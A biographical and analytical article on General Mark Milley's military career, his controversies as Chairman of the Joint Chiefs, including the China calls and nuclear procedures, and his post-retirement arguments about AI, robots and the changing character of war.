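# General Mark Milley: Military Career and Views on AI in War

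## From Princeton to Army Chief of Staff, 1980–2019

Mark A. Milley (born 20 June 1958 in Winchester, Massachusetts) is a retired United States Army general. From October 2019 to September 2023 he was the 20th Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the highest-ranking officer in the US armed forces and the principal military adviser to the president. Before that he spent four years as Chief of Staff of the Army, its senior officer. His time as chairman made him one of the most controversial American generals in decades. Since retiring he has written and spoken about how artificial intelligence and robots are changing how wars are fought.

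### Units, offices and the law

Milley became an officer through the Reserve Officers' Training Corps (ROTC), which trains students at civilian universities for a commission while they take an ordinary degree. *Who was General Mark Milley before he was 'The Chairman'?*, a profile by the military news site Task & Purpose, reports that he considered West Point, the Army's own academy, but that his father got a cadet to give him a frank tour. His father was a Navy corpsman who had landed at Iwo Jima and distrusted officers. The Daily Princetonian (2019), the student newspaper of Milley's university, quoted a remark that the country has "very rarely" had an Army chief or a chairman without an academy degree. That is an exaggeration, at least for chairmen, since by Task & Purpose's count only 12 of the 19 before Milley attended West Point or the Naval Academy. Milley was the first chairman who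 had been an undergraduate at an Ivy League university.

Army officers advance through progressively larger units, each containing several smaller ones, and Milley led a unit at every level. The troop numbers below are approximate because they vary by unit type and period.

| Unit | Usual strength | Milley's command |
|---|---|---|
| Special Forces team | 12 | Team 543, 5th Special Forces Group, early 1980s |
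| Company | 100–200 | Two light infantry companies, 7th Infantry Division, California |
| Battalion | 500–1,000 | 1st Battalion, 506th Infantry, South Korea, 1996–98 |
| Brigade | 3,000–5,000 | 2nd Brigade Combat Team, 10th Mountain Division, to 2005 |
| Division | 10,000–15,000 | 10th Mountain Division, 2011–12 |
| Corps | Two or more divisions | III Corps, 2012–14 |

Milley's two highest offices carry less power to give orders than their titles suggest. In war, the president gives orders to the secretary of defense, who passes them to the combatant commanders, the senior officers who each run US operations in a region such as the Middle East or in a field such as nuclear forces. The Chief of Staff of the Army is outside this chain of command. Milley described the job in his written answers to the Senate Armed Services Committee, *Advance Policy Questions for General Mark A. Milley, USA*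 (2015). The chief presides over the Army Staff, takes its plans to the Secretary of the Army, who is a civilian, and carries out the ones the secretary approves. He also helps decide what weapons the Army needs. He manages an institution that recruits, trains and equips the soldiers whom the combatant commanders lead in war.

The chairman gives military advice to the president, the secretary of defense and the National Security Council, plans strategic direction, and develops doctrine for the services to use together. Federal law bars him from commanding any of the armed forces. The service chiefs serve with him on the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and each may submit advice that disagrees with his. Milley told the senators he would use that right where appropriate. Milley's last wartime command ended in February 2014, more than five years before he became chairman.

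### From the tank battalion to the 10th Mountain Division

Milley graduated from Princeton in 1980 with a degree in politics and a 185-page thesis on the Irish Republican Army as a guerrilla organisation. The Army commissioned him in its armor branch and sent him to a tank battalion of the 82nd Airborne Division as assistant maintenance officer. He later led a platoon there. These details are in III Corps and Fort Hood's *Lieutenant General Mark A. Milley*, the fullest official list of his postings up to 2012.

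Milley did not plan to stay in the Army, and he told Task & Purpose that he took it in chunks of about five years. In 1982 he finished Special Forces training and took over a 12-man team of qualified combat divers. Such teams often work beside foreign troops, and a young captain leading one depends heavily on sergeants who know far more than he does. He then moved to the infantry, first with the 7th Infantry Division in California, where he commanded two companies and then planned a battalion's operations. His deployments in these years included the US invasion of Panama in 1989 and the intervention in Haiti in 1994.

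From 1996 to 1998 Milley commanded a battalion in South Korea, close to the border with North Korea. It was his first command of several hundred soldiers. He then observed visiting battalions in mock combat at the Army's training centre at Fort Polk, Louisiana. He also earned master's degrees in international relations from Columbia University and in national security and strategic studies from the Naval War College. He served as operations officer and chief of staff of the 25th Infantry Division, then led a brigade-sized task force in Bosnia.

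Sources give conflicting dates for his service in Iraq and Afghanistan, partly because the official biographies list deployments without dates. The biographies also differ on small points, such as whether he served in six, seven or eight divisions. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *General Mark Alexander Milley* calls the Bosnian mission Operation Joint Endeavor, while *Retired General Mark A. Milley*, from the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense since 2025), calls it Operation Joint Forge. Joint Forge must be right for the task force he commanded, since Joint Endeavor ended in 1996 and he went to Bosnia with the task force only after Korea.

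Milley deployed first to Afghanistan, with the 2nd Brigade of the 10th Mountain Division, in 2003 or early 2004. Al-Monitor (2018), a news site on the Middle East, dated the mission to 14 years earlier. His orders were to teach an Afghan unit to use Soviet-era weapons. The base was rubbish-strewn ground behind a warehouse, and colleagues remembered him haggling with local contractors to get American troops fed. The tour must have ended by early summer 2004, because CENTCOM's *MNF-Iraq* (2004), a 17 July release from the US headquarters for the Middle East, announced that about 2,000 of the brigade's soldiers had recently driven from Kuwait to Baghdad to serve there for a year. Lloyd Austin, who would be secretary of defense during much of Milley's chairmanship, commanded the division at the time.

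Milley served in Iraq from mid-2004 to mid-2005. He had put his brigade together from ten locations, and he told the military's news service, in DVIDS's *Making the Brigade* (2004), that the first soldiers left 36 days after the order came. Some of the soldiers normally played the enemy at American training centres. The brigade's area grew to include Baghdad's airport and Abu Ghraib prison. On the night of 2 April 2005, while insurgents were attacking the prison, Milley and his escort found anti-tank mines across a bridge on the main supply route. Two American tanks carrying wounded men approached from the far side, and nobody could reach them by radio. Milley ran across the mined bridge and stopped them. This account comes from Task & Purpose, whose main source was Ross Davidson, Milley's operations officer. Davidson recommended Milley for a medal for valour, but Milley refused to send the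 paperwork on.

Milley then held staff posts in Washington, on the Joint Staff and as military assistant to the secretary of defense. He next became a deputy commander of the 101st Airborne Division and went with it to eastern Afghanistan. DVIDS's video *Brig. Gen. Milley Part 3* (2008) shows him there in July 2008, talking to CNN about attacks in Kunar province, and he later dated the tour to 2008–09. The commonly repeated date of April 2008 for his departure from the division is therefore too early. *Division commander visits deployed Soldiers* (Stewart, 2012) gives 4 November 2011 as the date he returned to the 10th Mountain Division as its commander. He moved up to III Corps, at Fort Hood in Texas, at the end of 2012.

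### The Joint Command in Afghanistan, 2013–14

His third Afghan tour ran from May 2013 to February 2014. Boyd (2016), in *Q&A*, described him as the second-highest general on the ground. The International Security Assistance Force, the NATO-led coalition, had two top headquarters. General Joseph Dunford, its commander, dealt with President Hamid Karzai and the allied capitals, while Milley's headquarters, the Joint Command, ran daily operations across the country. By then this mostly meant training and advising Afghan forces, but it also meant closing bases. The coalition had gone from about 800 bases and outposts to 89 by the time he left. In Princeton Alumni Weekly, Milley recalled sleeping four hours a night, perhaps five on a good night, and said 122 American and allied soldiers were killed during his time in the job.

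The summer of 2013 was the first in which Afghan soldiers and police led the fighting, and Milley gave reporters two long assessments of their performance. In a September briefing transcribed by the Department of Defense (2013), he said they numbered almost 350,000, whereas there had been no national army or police during his first tour. They led well over 90 per cent of operations, and between 50 and 100 of them were killed every week. Milley took their endurance as evidence of strength, since no unit had broken under its casualties. He did not believe that the Taliban could retake power "under current conditions", or that this was likely any time soon. When an NBC reporter asked how he knew the Taliban were not simply waiting for the foreigners to leave, he said it was possible, but that in his professional judgment they were not.

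Milley was bolder in a second briefing in January 2014, when he told reporters that the Taliban knew they were "on the edge of strategic defeat" (Department of Defense, 2014). He said Afghan forces had lost perhaps 100 to 150 of several thousand firefights, and he cited polls in which 92 per cent of Afghans expressed confidence in their army and only 10 to 15 per cent supported the Taliban. If Afghanistan held an acceptable election and signed security agreements with the United States and NATO, he said, the Taliban would have taken a mortal blow.

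The new Afghan government signed both agreements in September 2014, after a disputed election that ended in a power-sharing deal. A year later, the Taliban seized the city of Kunduz and held it for days. In August 2021, as the last American troops were withdrawing, much of the Afghan army that Milley had praised surrendered or went home. The Taliban captured most of the provincial capitals in less than two weeks and entered Kabul on August 15.

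Milley had in fact named several of the weaknesses that mattered. In January 2014, Tom Bowman of National Public Radio asked him why the Americans couldn't just leave if things were going so well. Milley answered that an army needs more than tactics. He said the Afghans still could not reliably move spare parts, manage personnel, budget through their ministries or train enough pilots, and he expected them to wait some years for the aircraft they needed. In 2021 the United States withdrew its aircraft, and most of the foreign contractors who kept the Afghan aircraft flying also left.

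Milley was wrong about cohesion. Afghan units that did not break in 2013 could still call for American air strikes and rely on American supplies, so their record was weak evidence of how they would perform alone. Robert Burns of the Associated Press raised this problem with him, asking what would happen if no US forces remained a year later, and Milley declined to speculate. He also kept comparing Afghanistan with the ruined country of his first tour, which may have misled him because almost everything had improved since then.

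### Chief of Staff of the Army, 2015–2019

In August 2014 Milley took over Army Forces Command, which trains the Army's fighting units based in the continental United States and prepares them to deploy. He said it included 70 to 80 per cent of the Army, counting reserves and the National Guard. So he knew the force was in poor condition when President Barack Obama nominated him as chief of staff the next spring.

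Senator John McCain opened the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Consider the Nomination of General Mark A. Milley* (2015) by saying that the active Army had shrunk from a peak of 570,000 soldiers to 490,000 and was due to fall to 450,000. He said that only a third of its brigades were ready for decisive operations, while the outgoing chief had said the figure should be nearer 70 per cent. Milley told the committee that the Army existed to win in ground combat and that all its other tasks were secondary. Defense News (2015) reported that he also named Russia as the top threat because only Russia had the nuclear weapons to destroy the United States. He took office as Chief of Staff on 14 August 2015.

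Milley made readiness for ground combat his first priority. The Army considers a unit ready when it has the people, working equipment and training to fight immediately. After 14 years of patrols and counterinsurgency, brigades had to practice again for battle against another army. Readiness also competed with new weapons for money. The three reforms for which his tenure is best known date from 2017 and 2018.

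**Army Futures Command.** At the hearing, McCain had listed failed weapons programmes, including the Comanche helicopter and the Future Combat System, on which the Army had spent billions without fielding them. Part of the trouble was that separate organisations wrote the requirements, ran the laboratories and bought the weapons. In 2018 Milley and the Secretary of the Army, Mark Esper, set up a new command in Austin, Texas, close to technology companies and a large university, and gave it equal standing with the Army's three other major commands. Its eight teams each covered one field, such as long-range missiles or combat vehicles, and combined soldiers, engineers, testers and buyers. The teams were to try prototypes early and then settle the requirement, instead of spending years writing it first. Milley argued that an Army that failed to adapt to the changing character of war would lose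 the next war.

The results were mixed. The Army received its first new long-range Precision Strike Missiles in 2023. In 2025 it cancelled the M10 Booker, a light tank that the Army did not call one, and whose advantages Milley had described to West Point cadets at a football game in December 2022. Army Futures Command lost some of its authority over research and buying to civilian officials in 2022. In October 2025 the Army merged it with Training and Doctrine Command to form the Transformation and Training Command, also in Austin.

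**Security Force Assistance Brigades**, which the Army announced in February 2017, grew out of the kind of work Milley had done in Afghanistan. The Army had been advising foreign armies by pulling officers and sergeants out of ordinary brigades, which left junior soldiers at home without leaders and unable to train properly. An assistance brigade has about 800 people, nearly all experienced officers and sergeants, and advising is its permanent job. Ordinary brigades keep their leaders, so Milley could present the idea as a readiness measure. In a large war, the Army could also add recruits to an assistance brigade to form a full combat brigade faster than it could build one from nothing. Milley said the advisers were not Special Forces, though some of their training was similar.

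The first brigade went to Afghanistan in 2018, and the Army eventually formed six, one of them in the National Guard. They could not prevent the collapse of the Afghan forces, and after 2021 they worked mainly with allies and partners in Europe, Asia, Africa and Latin America. In 2025 the Army decided to cut their number and move experienced soldiers back to other units, but a smaller version of the program continued into 2026.

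In 2018, Esper and Milley introduced the Army Combat Fitness Test to replace the push-ups, sit-ups and two-mile run that soldiers had done for nearly 40 years. Its six events were modelled on the physical work of combat and included a deadlift, a backward throw of a ten-pound ball and a shuttle run in which the soldier drags a sled and carries weights. The original scoring made no allowance for age or sex and based its standards on the demands of a soldier's job. Milley argued that ground combat is brutal and that the weak would not withstand it.

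The planned start in October 2020 slipped. Far more women than men failed in the trials, and Congress ordered an independent review. In 2022 the Army dropped the leg tuck, in which a soldier hangs from a bar and pulls the knees up, and adopted scoring by age and sex before making the test official. In June 2025 it replaced the test with the Army Fitness Test, which drops the ball throw, keeps the other five events, and holds men and women in combat jobs to one standard. Of the three reforms, this one has had the clearest lasting effect, since soldiers in 2026 still take most of Milley's test.

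### The Iraq War study

The Army had commissioned its own history of the Iraq War before Milley became chief. The authors frankly criticized decisions by senior commanders in two volumes totaling some 1,300 pages and half a million words. In 2018, Milley wanted to read the whole work before publication, and he had a panel of outside scholars review it. The panel was enthusiastic, and one reviewer called the work the gold standard in official history, but Milley still held it back to review it further himself.

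In October 2018 a *Wall Street Journal* reporter asked him about the delay. Milley then reversed himself and ordered official publication. He agreed to write a foreword, praised the authors and said he hoped to have the study out by the holidays. Within days, two Democrats on the House Armed Services Committee, Jackie Speier and Ruben Gallego, wrote angrily to the Army's leaders, and Speier said publicly that the Army was unwilling to air its mistakes.

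Speier's reading is hard to dismiss because Milley kept waiting after his own reviewers had approved the work, and he acted only when a newspaper was about to report the delay. Still, a chief might reasonably want to read a work of that size before publishing it in the Army's name, and Milley had commanded a brigade in the war it described. The volumes appeared on 17 January 2019, after President Trump had announced that he would nominate Milley as chairman.

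## Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, 2019–2023, and the disputes that followed

Trump chose Milley as chairman over General David Goldfein of the Air Force, whom Jim Mattis, the secretary of defense, and Joseph Dunford, the outgoing chairman, both favoured. Milley had first been a candidate for the top American post in Europe, but after an interview Trump picked him for the chairmanship, and announced the choice on 8 December 2018. The Senate confirmed him by 89 votes to 1 on 25 July 2019. Trump was accusing Milley of treason within two years of Milley taking office.

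### Lafayette Square

On 1 June 2020, during the protests over the murder of George Floyd, federal officers and police used tear gas and other riot-control weapons to drive demonstrators away from Lafayette Square, opposite the White House. About half an hour later Trump walked across the square to pose for photographs at St. John's Church, and Milley walked with him in combat uniform. Former officers criticised him sharply. The presence of the country's senior general made it look as if the armed forces had taken a side.

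Milley apologised on 11 June in a recorded commencement speech for the National Defense University. "I should not have been there," he said, because his presence had created a perception that the military was involved in domestic politics. He and Mark Esper, by then secretary of defense, testified to the House Armed Services Committee on 9 July about the military's part in the protests.

Accounts of what happened in private come mainly from books. In *Peril* (2021), Bob Woodward and Robert Costa of the Washington Post wrote that Milley was in fatigues because the White House had called him away from a planned visit to an FBI operations centre, and that he left before the photographs once he and Esper saw what the walk was for. Woodward and Costa agreed not to reveal who had told them what, so readers cannot tell which passages come from Milley. Esper's memoir, *A Sacred Oath* (2022), is a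 first-hand account, though by a man Trump had fired. Esper wrote that Trump asked whether soldiers could shoot protesters, and that Trump insulted Esper, Milley and the vice president after Milley explained that he had no command authority over the troops Trump wanted to send in.

Milley also wrote a letter of resignation, dated 8 June, but never delivered it. In it he accused Trump of politicising the military and doing irreparable harm to the country. *The Divider* (2022), Peter Baker and Susan Glasser's history of Trump's first term, printed the letter and reported that Milley decided to stay and "fight from the inside". If he did say this, it is more troubling than the walk, for which he apologised within ten days. An officer who cannot in conscience serve a president may resign, but staying on in order to resist him is much harder to justify.

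### The calls to General Li

Milley telephoned General Li Zuocheng of China's People's Liberation Army on 30 October 2020, four days before the presidential election, and again on 8 January 2021, two days after Trump's supporters stormed the Capitol. The two men had met in Beijing in 2016. The calls became public in September 2021 through the book *Peril*. DW's *US General defends calls with Chinese military* (2021) summarised the charge that the calls were secret and that Milley had promised to warn China before an American attack.

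Milley answered under oath on 28 September 2021, at the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on the Conclusion of Military Operations in Afghanistan* (2021). He said intelligence had shown that the Chinese were worried about an American attack, and that he had coordinated both calls "before and after" with the staffs of Esper and Christopher Miller. Miller had become acting secretary when Trump fired Esper in November 2020.

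The evidence for the October call is good. A Pentagon report published in November 2021 confirmed that the Chinese had been worried and that in mid-October Esper had directed Milley and Chad Sbragia, the Pentagon official responsible for China policy, to reassure them. It is less clear whether Trump knew. PBS's *Gen. Milley explains his calls with China over concerns about President Trump* quoted Milley as saying that his task was to convey "presidential orders and intent". The Salina Post (2021) quoted him as saying that the secretary had directed him to convey Trump's intent. The second wording fits the Pentagon's finding that the instruction came from Esper. Trump called the book's account fabricated and said he had never thought of attacking China, but added that if the account was true, Milley had acted behind his back.

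Woodward and Costa quoted Milley as telling Li in October, "If we're going to attack, I'm going to call you ahead of time." Milley partly confirmed this the next day, when he testified before the House Armed Services Committee. He said he had told Li that there would be no attack, that tensions between great powers would build visibly before any war, with officials calling back and forth, and that he would probably call Li himself. He also insisted that he would never "tip off any enemy" to an actual plan (Task & Purpose, *Milley defends call to 'very nervous' Chinese officials*). The remark is much less alarming in context, because he was arguing that a surprise attack was impossible. It was still a careless thing for an American general to say to a Chinese one, and he had no authority to promise it.

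Milley's own account is the main evidence for the January call. In his opening statement, transcribed in Rev's *Gen. Mark Milley Testimony on Calls with China Transcript* (2021), he said that the Chinese had asked for the call on 31 December, a week before the attack on the Capitol, and that Sbragia's office had helped to arrange it. He said that eleven people sat in, compared with eight in October. With that many people listening, the call was hardly secret in the usual sense. Afterwards he told the secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, and the White House chief of staff, Mark Meadows, about the call and briefed Miller.

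Miller's statements were inconsistent. On 15 September 2021 he told Fox News that he had not authorised the call and that Milley should resign. Two days later he told CNN that he had been criticising the October call, which took place before he was acting secretary, and that he would probably not have been told about such routine contacts. He told Politico that Milley had "almost certainly" informed him of the January call, though he did not remember receiving a detailed report after the call. His account therefore only partly supported Milley's testimony about January.

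### Nuclear orders

The more serious allegation is about what Milley did later on 8 January. Only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons, and he may consult advisers first but needs nobody's consent. Officers at the National Military Command Center, the Pentagon's round-the-clock operations room, connect the conference call, verify that the caller is the president and transmit his order. The chairman would normally join the call as an adviser. Milley was restating the procedure if he told these officers to make sure he was on the call, but he was claiming a veto that the law does not give him if he told them to hold an order until he agreed to it.

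Woodward and Costa wrote that Milley feared Trump might "go rogue", called the senior operations officers to his office and had each of them confirm that they would follow the procedure. They quote him as saying he was "part of that procedure", which fits the view that he was only restating existing rules. But they also wrote that he wanted to "inject, if not require" a second opinion, which fits the view that he was adding a check of his own. They compared him to James Schlesinger, the secretary of defense who in 1974 reportedly told commanders to check with him before acting on unusual orders from President Richard Nixon.

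Milley gave the Senate committee a less dramatic account. Nancy Pelosi, the Democratic Speaker of the House, had telephoned him that day to ask whether Trump could launch nuclear weapons on his own. Milley explained the process to her, then briefly reviewed the procedures with his staff and told Miller about her call. He denied the book's claim that he had agreed with Pelosi that the president was crazy, and said he was not qualified to judge Trump's mental health. CNN's *Memos from Milley Show Timeline of Communications Between Trump's Defense Department* (2021) quotes a memo he gave the committee, which states that he never tried to "usurp authority, or insert myself into the chain of command".

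He also distinguished the chain of command, which does not include the chairman, from a chain of communication, which does. The distinction has a basis in law, which allows a president to route his communications with the combatant commanders through the chairman, though this gives the chairman no power over their content.

### Adviser or commander?

Two Republicans, Senator Chuck Grassley of Iowa and Jim Banks of Indiana, then a congressman and now a senator, have made the most detailed case against Milley. They set it out in an August 2022 letter to the Pentagon's inspector general, which Sen. Grassley's office (2025) later published with a second request. They argue that Schlesinger is a poor precedent because he was a civilian directly below the president in the chain of command, whereas a general who does the same thing puts a soldier's judgment above the elected commander-in-chief's.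 They ask why Milley did not take his fears to Miller first. They also see a contradiction between his sworn statement that he was certain Trump did not intend to attack China and the account in *Peril*, where he takes precautions against a sudden order to use force. Finally, they accuse him of disparaging the president to journalists while in uniform.

People who oppose Trump can also make the case against Milley. Alexander Vindman, a retired officer who testified in Trump's first impeachment, said that Milley had to resign if he had really broken the chain of command. If a general blocks an order because he distrusts the president, later generals could use that precedent against a better president, and voters cannot remove them.

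His defenders point to the danger that China, a nuclear power, might have acted first if its commanders thought an attack was coming. They see talking to foreign counterparts to prevent this as an ordinary part of his job. Dunford had revived regular meetings with the Russian chief of staff, and Milley had continued them in Bern in December 2019. The civilian secretary also wanted the Chinese reassured. His defenders consider the nuclear meeting sensible because officers should know a procedure before a crisis, and Milley neither refused nor delayed any order. They included John Bolton, Trump's former national security adviser, and Democratic senators.

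Milley's defense of the calls is stronger than the case against them. He made the October call on Esper's instruction, and no public evidence shows that he hid the January call from his superiors. The accusation of treason was never plausible, since the Constitution limits treason to making war on the United States or helping its enemies, and the country was not at war with China.

The nuclear meeting is harder to judge because what Milley told the officers is still in dispute. He testified under oath, but he had good reason to describe the meeting mildly. Grassley and Banks treat thoughts that Woodward and Costa attribute to Milley as things he said to them. Milley admitted to the Senate that he had spoken to Woodward, but he repeatedly said he had not read the books, which let him avoid saying whether they were accurate. This is the weakest part of his defence, because he could have read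 the relevant pages in an hour.

In May 2023 the inspector general, Robert Storch, decided that no further inquiry was warranted. His letter, released by the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General (2023), describes a review of four books, Milley's sworn testimony, classified records and documents he requested from Milley, but gives no reasons for the decision. Grassley and Banks (2023) called the reply "deeply unsatisfactory", and on this point they were right. Storch may have had good grounds, but without explaining them he could not settle a public dispute about what a general had said to his subordinates.

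### Afghanistan and Ukraine

In November 2020, Milley received a sudden order, signed by Trump, to withdraw every soldier from Afghanistan by 15 January. Woodward and Costa wrote that two Trump loyalists had drafted it without consulting national security officials. Trump's advisers got it rescinded, and Trump reduced the force to 2,500 instead. President Joe Biden kept Milley on in 2021, and they soon disagreed about Afghanistan.

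Milley told the Senate in September 2021 that since the previous autumn he had thought the United States should keep about 2,500 troops in Afghanistan, perhaps rising to 3,500, while it pressed for a negotiated settlement. He had met Taliban representatives in Doha in December 2020 to encourage talks with the Afghan government. General Kenneth McKenzie, who commanded US forces in the region, gave similar testimony. Biden had told ABC News in August that he could not recall any military adviser urging him to keep 2,500 troops. Milley would not describe his private conversations with the president, but the two generals' testimony is hard to reconcile with Biden's statement.

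Milley's advice to keep 2,500 troops in Afghanistan may have been wrong. The Taliban had largely stopped attacking Americans because Trump's agreement with them, signed in February 2020, promised a complete withdrawal by May 2021. If the troops had stayed, the attacks would probably have resumed, and 2,500 might not have been enough.

Milley's public assessments that summer were poor. On 21 July he said that the Taliban held about half of the country's districts and that momentum was "sort of" with them. After Kabul fell on 15 August, he said he had seen nothing to indicate that the army and government would collapse in 11 days. Two weeks later an American drone struck a car in Kabul, and Milley called it a "righteous strike". In mid-September the Pentagon admitted that the strike had killed ten civilians, seven of them children.

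He was more candid at the September hearing. Lucas (2021), in *7 Takeaways as Milley, Austin, McKenzie Testify on Afghanistan, China Phone Calls*, noted that most of the questions concerned the withdrawal. Milley called the evacuation a logistical success but the war's end "a strategic failure". He also explained why the military had misjudged the Afghan army, which he had confidently praised in 2013 and 2014. He said that the Americans had pulled their advisers out of its lower units years before and that, although they could still count trucks and guns from a distance, no machine could measure soldiers' will to fight.

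Republicans had demanded Milley's resignation after a suicide bomber killed 13 American service members and some 170 other people at Kabul airport on 26 August. Senator Tom Cotton asked him why he hadn't resigned when Biden rejected his advice. Milley answered that a president does not have to take a general's advice, and that an officer's resignation over rejected advice would be an act of political defiance. He added that his father had not had the choice of resigning at Iwo Jima.

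That answer is sound on its own terms and consistent with his letter of June 2020, in which he objected to what he saw as the misuse of the armed forces against American political life. In 2021, by contrast, he had lost a policy argument. Critics who wanted him to resign over Afghanistan were asking him to put the kind of pressure on a president that Grassley and Banks condemn.

His remarks on Ukraine caused a smaller dispute. In November 2022, just after Ukrainian forces retook the city of Kherson, he said that they were unlikely to drive the Russians out of the whole country soon, and that winter might offer a chance for a political solution. Supporters of Ukraine thought he was encouraging Russia to wait, and the White House stressed that Ukraine would decide when to negotiate. In February 2023, Milley said Russia had lost "strategically, operationally and tactically".

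Ukraine's 2023 offensive failed to reach the Sea of Azov, so Milley's estimate of what Ukraine's army could do was more accurate than the optimists'. But the setback is weak evidence about whether a settlement was available in 2022, because that also depended on terms Russia would accept and keep.

### Retirement, pardon and review

Trump returned to the calls in September 2023, a week before Milley retired. He wrote on Truth Social that Milley's dealings with China were so egregious that "in times gone by, the punishment would have been DEATH". Milley said he would take measures to protect his family. At his retirement ceremony on 29 September, he told the audience that soldiers do not swear an oath to a king, a tyrant or "a wannabe dictator". Milley did not name Trump, but the Los Angeles Times' *Defense secretary pulls Trump critic Gen. Milley's security clearance and protective detail*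 (2025) and most others took the phrase to mean him.

He was blunter in Woodward's *War*, published in October 2024, which quotes him calling Trump "the most dangerous person ever" and "fascist to the core". Milley also said he feared a court-martial if Trump won, which was legally possible because retired regular officers remain subject to military law.

Biden pardoned Milley on 19 January 2025, the day before Trump returned to office, and said the pardon was not an acknowledgment of wrongdoing. Within hours of the inauguration, workers took down Milley's portrait, which had hung in the Pentagon for ten days. Around midnight, Trump announced that he had dismissed Milley from an advisory council on infrastructure.

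On 28 January 2025 the new secretary of defense, Pete Hegseth, suspended Milley's security clearance and removed his bodyguards. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the government had assigned them because of threats after the American drone strike on the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in January 2020. Removing them exposed Milley to a danger from a foreign government that was unrelated to the dispute over his conduct.

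Hegseth also ordered the inspector general to look into that conduct. *Hegseth strips Milley of security detail, orders investigation* (Shane, 2025) described the inquiry as covering possible criminal charges as well as demotion. The order quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon's acting inspector general reviewing order of Mark Milley investigation* is narrower, requesting the facts so that Hegseth can decide whether to reopen the decision on Milley's retirement rank. The pardon protects Milley from federal prosecution for the acts it covers. It is unclear whether it also protects his four-star rank, since a demotion in retirement is an administrative decision and does not require a conviction.

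Grassley and Banks wrote to the acting inspector general, Steven Stebbins, on 8 May 2025. They accepted that Hegseth's request took priority but wanted answers to the questions they had asked in 2022 once it was finished. Military Times' *Senators demand new investigation into former Gen. Milley's conduct* (2025) reported the letter on 20 May.

No result of the review appears to have been made public by early December 2026. In early 2026 Colonel Dave Butler, the Army's head of public affairs and previously Milley's spokesman at the Joint Chiefs, retired, reportedly under pressure from Hegseth. The Washington Examiner's *Hegseth reportedly pushes out Army chief of public affairs* mentioned the review of Milley but gave no finding.

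## Work after retirement and the case for a different military

Most of Milley's jobs since retirement date from one week in February 2024. On 13 February, Georgetown University (2024) announced that he would be a distinguished fellow in residence in its Security Studies Program. The fellowship appears to be current, since Georgetown's profile, *Mark Milley*, describes it in the present tense and he spoke to public policy students there in February 2026. Princeton announced the same day that he would be a visiting professor and lecturer, an appointment that ran until June 2025, according to Axios' *Retired Gen. Mark Milley joins Georgetown, Princeton faculties* (2024).

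Two days later JPMorgan Chase, the biggest US bank, hired him to advise its board, executives and clients on dangers around the world (Bloomberg's *JPMorgan Hires Retired General Mark Milley as Senior Adviser*, 2024). It is unclear whether he still holds that job. He also advises the Renew Democracy Initiative, a group founded by the former chess champion Garry Kasparov, which lists him on its undated team page, *General Mark Milley*.

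Milley also speaks at universities and business events. Semafor's *Military generals report for duty on Wall Street* (2024) described him addressing private-equity executives at the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York, where he joked that he had spent his career in "a socialist organization" and was just settling into capitalism. Semafor reported that finance firms were offering retired commanders large pay rises and access to well-paid speaking engagements. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected to former officials secretly using their government contacts for Wall Street. Her complaint about secrecy does not apply well to Milley, since the bank announced his appointment, but outsiders cannot know what he tells its clients.

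### What changes in war and what does not

Milley began making his argument about technology before he retired. He gave the plainest version in a May 2023 speech, which the defence journal *PRISM* printed as *Innovation and National Security* (2023). He wrote a longer version for officers, *Strategic Inflection Point* (2023), in *Joint Force Quarterly*. He and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, then wrote *America Isn't Ready for the Wars of the Future*, which *Foreign Affairs* published in August 2024.

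Milley starts with a distinction between the nature and character of war, which he takes from Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian general who wrote *On War*. The nature of war is a violent contest of wills for political ends, full of fear, friction and chance, and it never changes. The character of war is how and where people fight, and with what weapons. It changes often, but Milley thinks it changes fundamentally only occasionally, most recently between the two world wars.

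By the 1930s all the great powers had motor vehicles, tanks, aircraft and radio. Germany was the first to combine them effectively, and it overran most of Europe in about 18 months. Milley concludes that a new technology is worth little until an army has trained and organised itself to use it. He also warns that the United States may not get 18 months to catch up next time.

The history supports him on the first point. France had more tanks than Germany in May 1940 and lost in six weeks. But Germany then lost the war to countries that could build far more weapons, so the same history supports the case for production capacity equally well. A June 2024 study of a possible war over Taiwan by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, drew that lesson from Ukraine. It found that Ukraine had repeatedly pioneered new ways to use drones, but that Russia had adapted quickly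 and expanded production on a scale Ukraine could not match (CNAS, 2024).

Milley also overstates how unusual the present is. In the May speech he called the current shift the largest fundamental change in the character of war in recorded history, but he gave no reason for ranking it above gunpowder or nuclear weapons. His account of the last fundamental change leaves out the atomic bomb, although he talked about Hiroshima in the same speech.

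His reasoning about the present goes through the basic tasks of fighting in order. A soldier must first survive, which is harder now that sensors are everywhere. Satellites watch the ground, and phones, GPS watches and fitness trackers give off signals. Whatever an army can see, it can hit from farther away, faster and more precisely than before. Robots can increasingly move by air, land and sea without crews. Artificial intelligence then shortens the time it takes to make sense of all this data and act on it, so the side that masters it first can decide faster than its enemy. Milley compared this to Napoleon, who wrote his orders at two in the morning and attacked before the British had finished their tea. (This is bad history, since Napoleon hardly ever faced a British army in person before Waterloo.)

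If forces are this easy to find, a large headquarters or a column of parked tanks will not last long. Milley therefore wants units that are small, widely spread and constantly moving. Enemies will try to cut their communications, and a radio transmission can give away a position, so junior leaders must be able to act without waiting for orders. Under this approach, which officers call mission command, the superior says what to achieve and why, and the subordinate works out how. A small unit can't win a battle alone, so the scattered units must sometimes combine their firepower against the same enemy.

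Supply is the weak point in Milley's proposal. He wants the units to be nearly self-sustaining, but troops who fire a lot need a lot of ammunition, and the vehicles that bring it are as visible as tanks. He expects robots and 3D printing to change how armies supply themselves but does not explain how they would solve this problem.

### The Joint Warfighting Concept

As chairman, Milley oversaw four years of wargames and experiments on the Joint Warfighting Concept, which describes how all the US services would fight a future war together. It was in its third version by May 2023. In *Joint Force Quarterly*, he listed seven tenets that it shares with the military's new basic doctrine.

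| Tenet | What it means |
|---|---|
| Integrated, combined joint force | The services and close allies plan together and share one picture of the battle |
| Expanded maneuver | Commanders seek advantage in space, cyberspace, the radio spectrum and people's thinking, as well as on land, at sea and in the air |
| Pulsed operations | Forces apply their strength in deliberate bursts to create or exploit an advantage |
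| Integrated command, agile control | Commanders connect sensors, weapons and decision-making across all the services |
| Global fires | Missiles, cyberattacks and other means strike together across several regions |
| Information advantage | Commanders use AI and data analysis to understand and decide faster |
| Resilient logistics | People and supplies reach the places commanders choose, when they choose |

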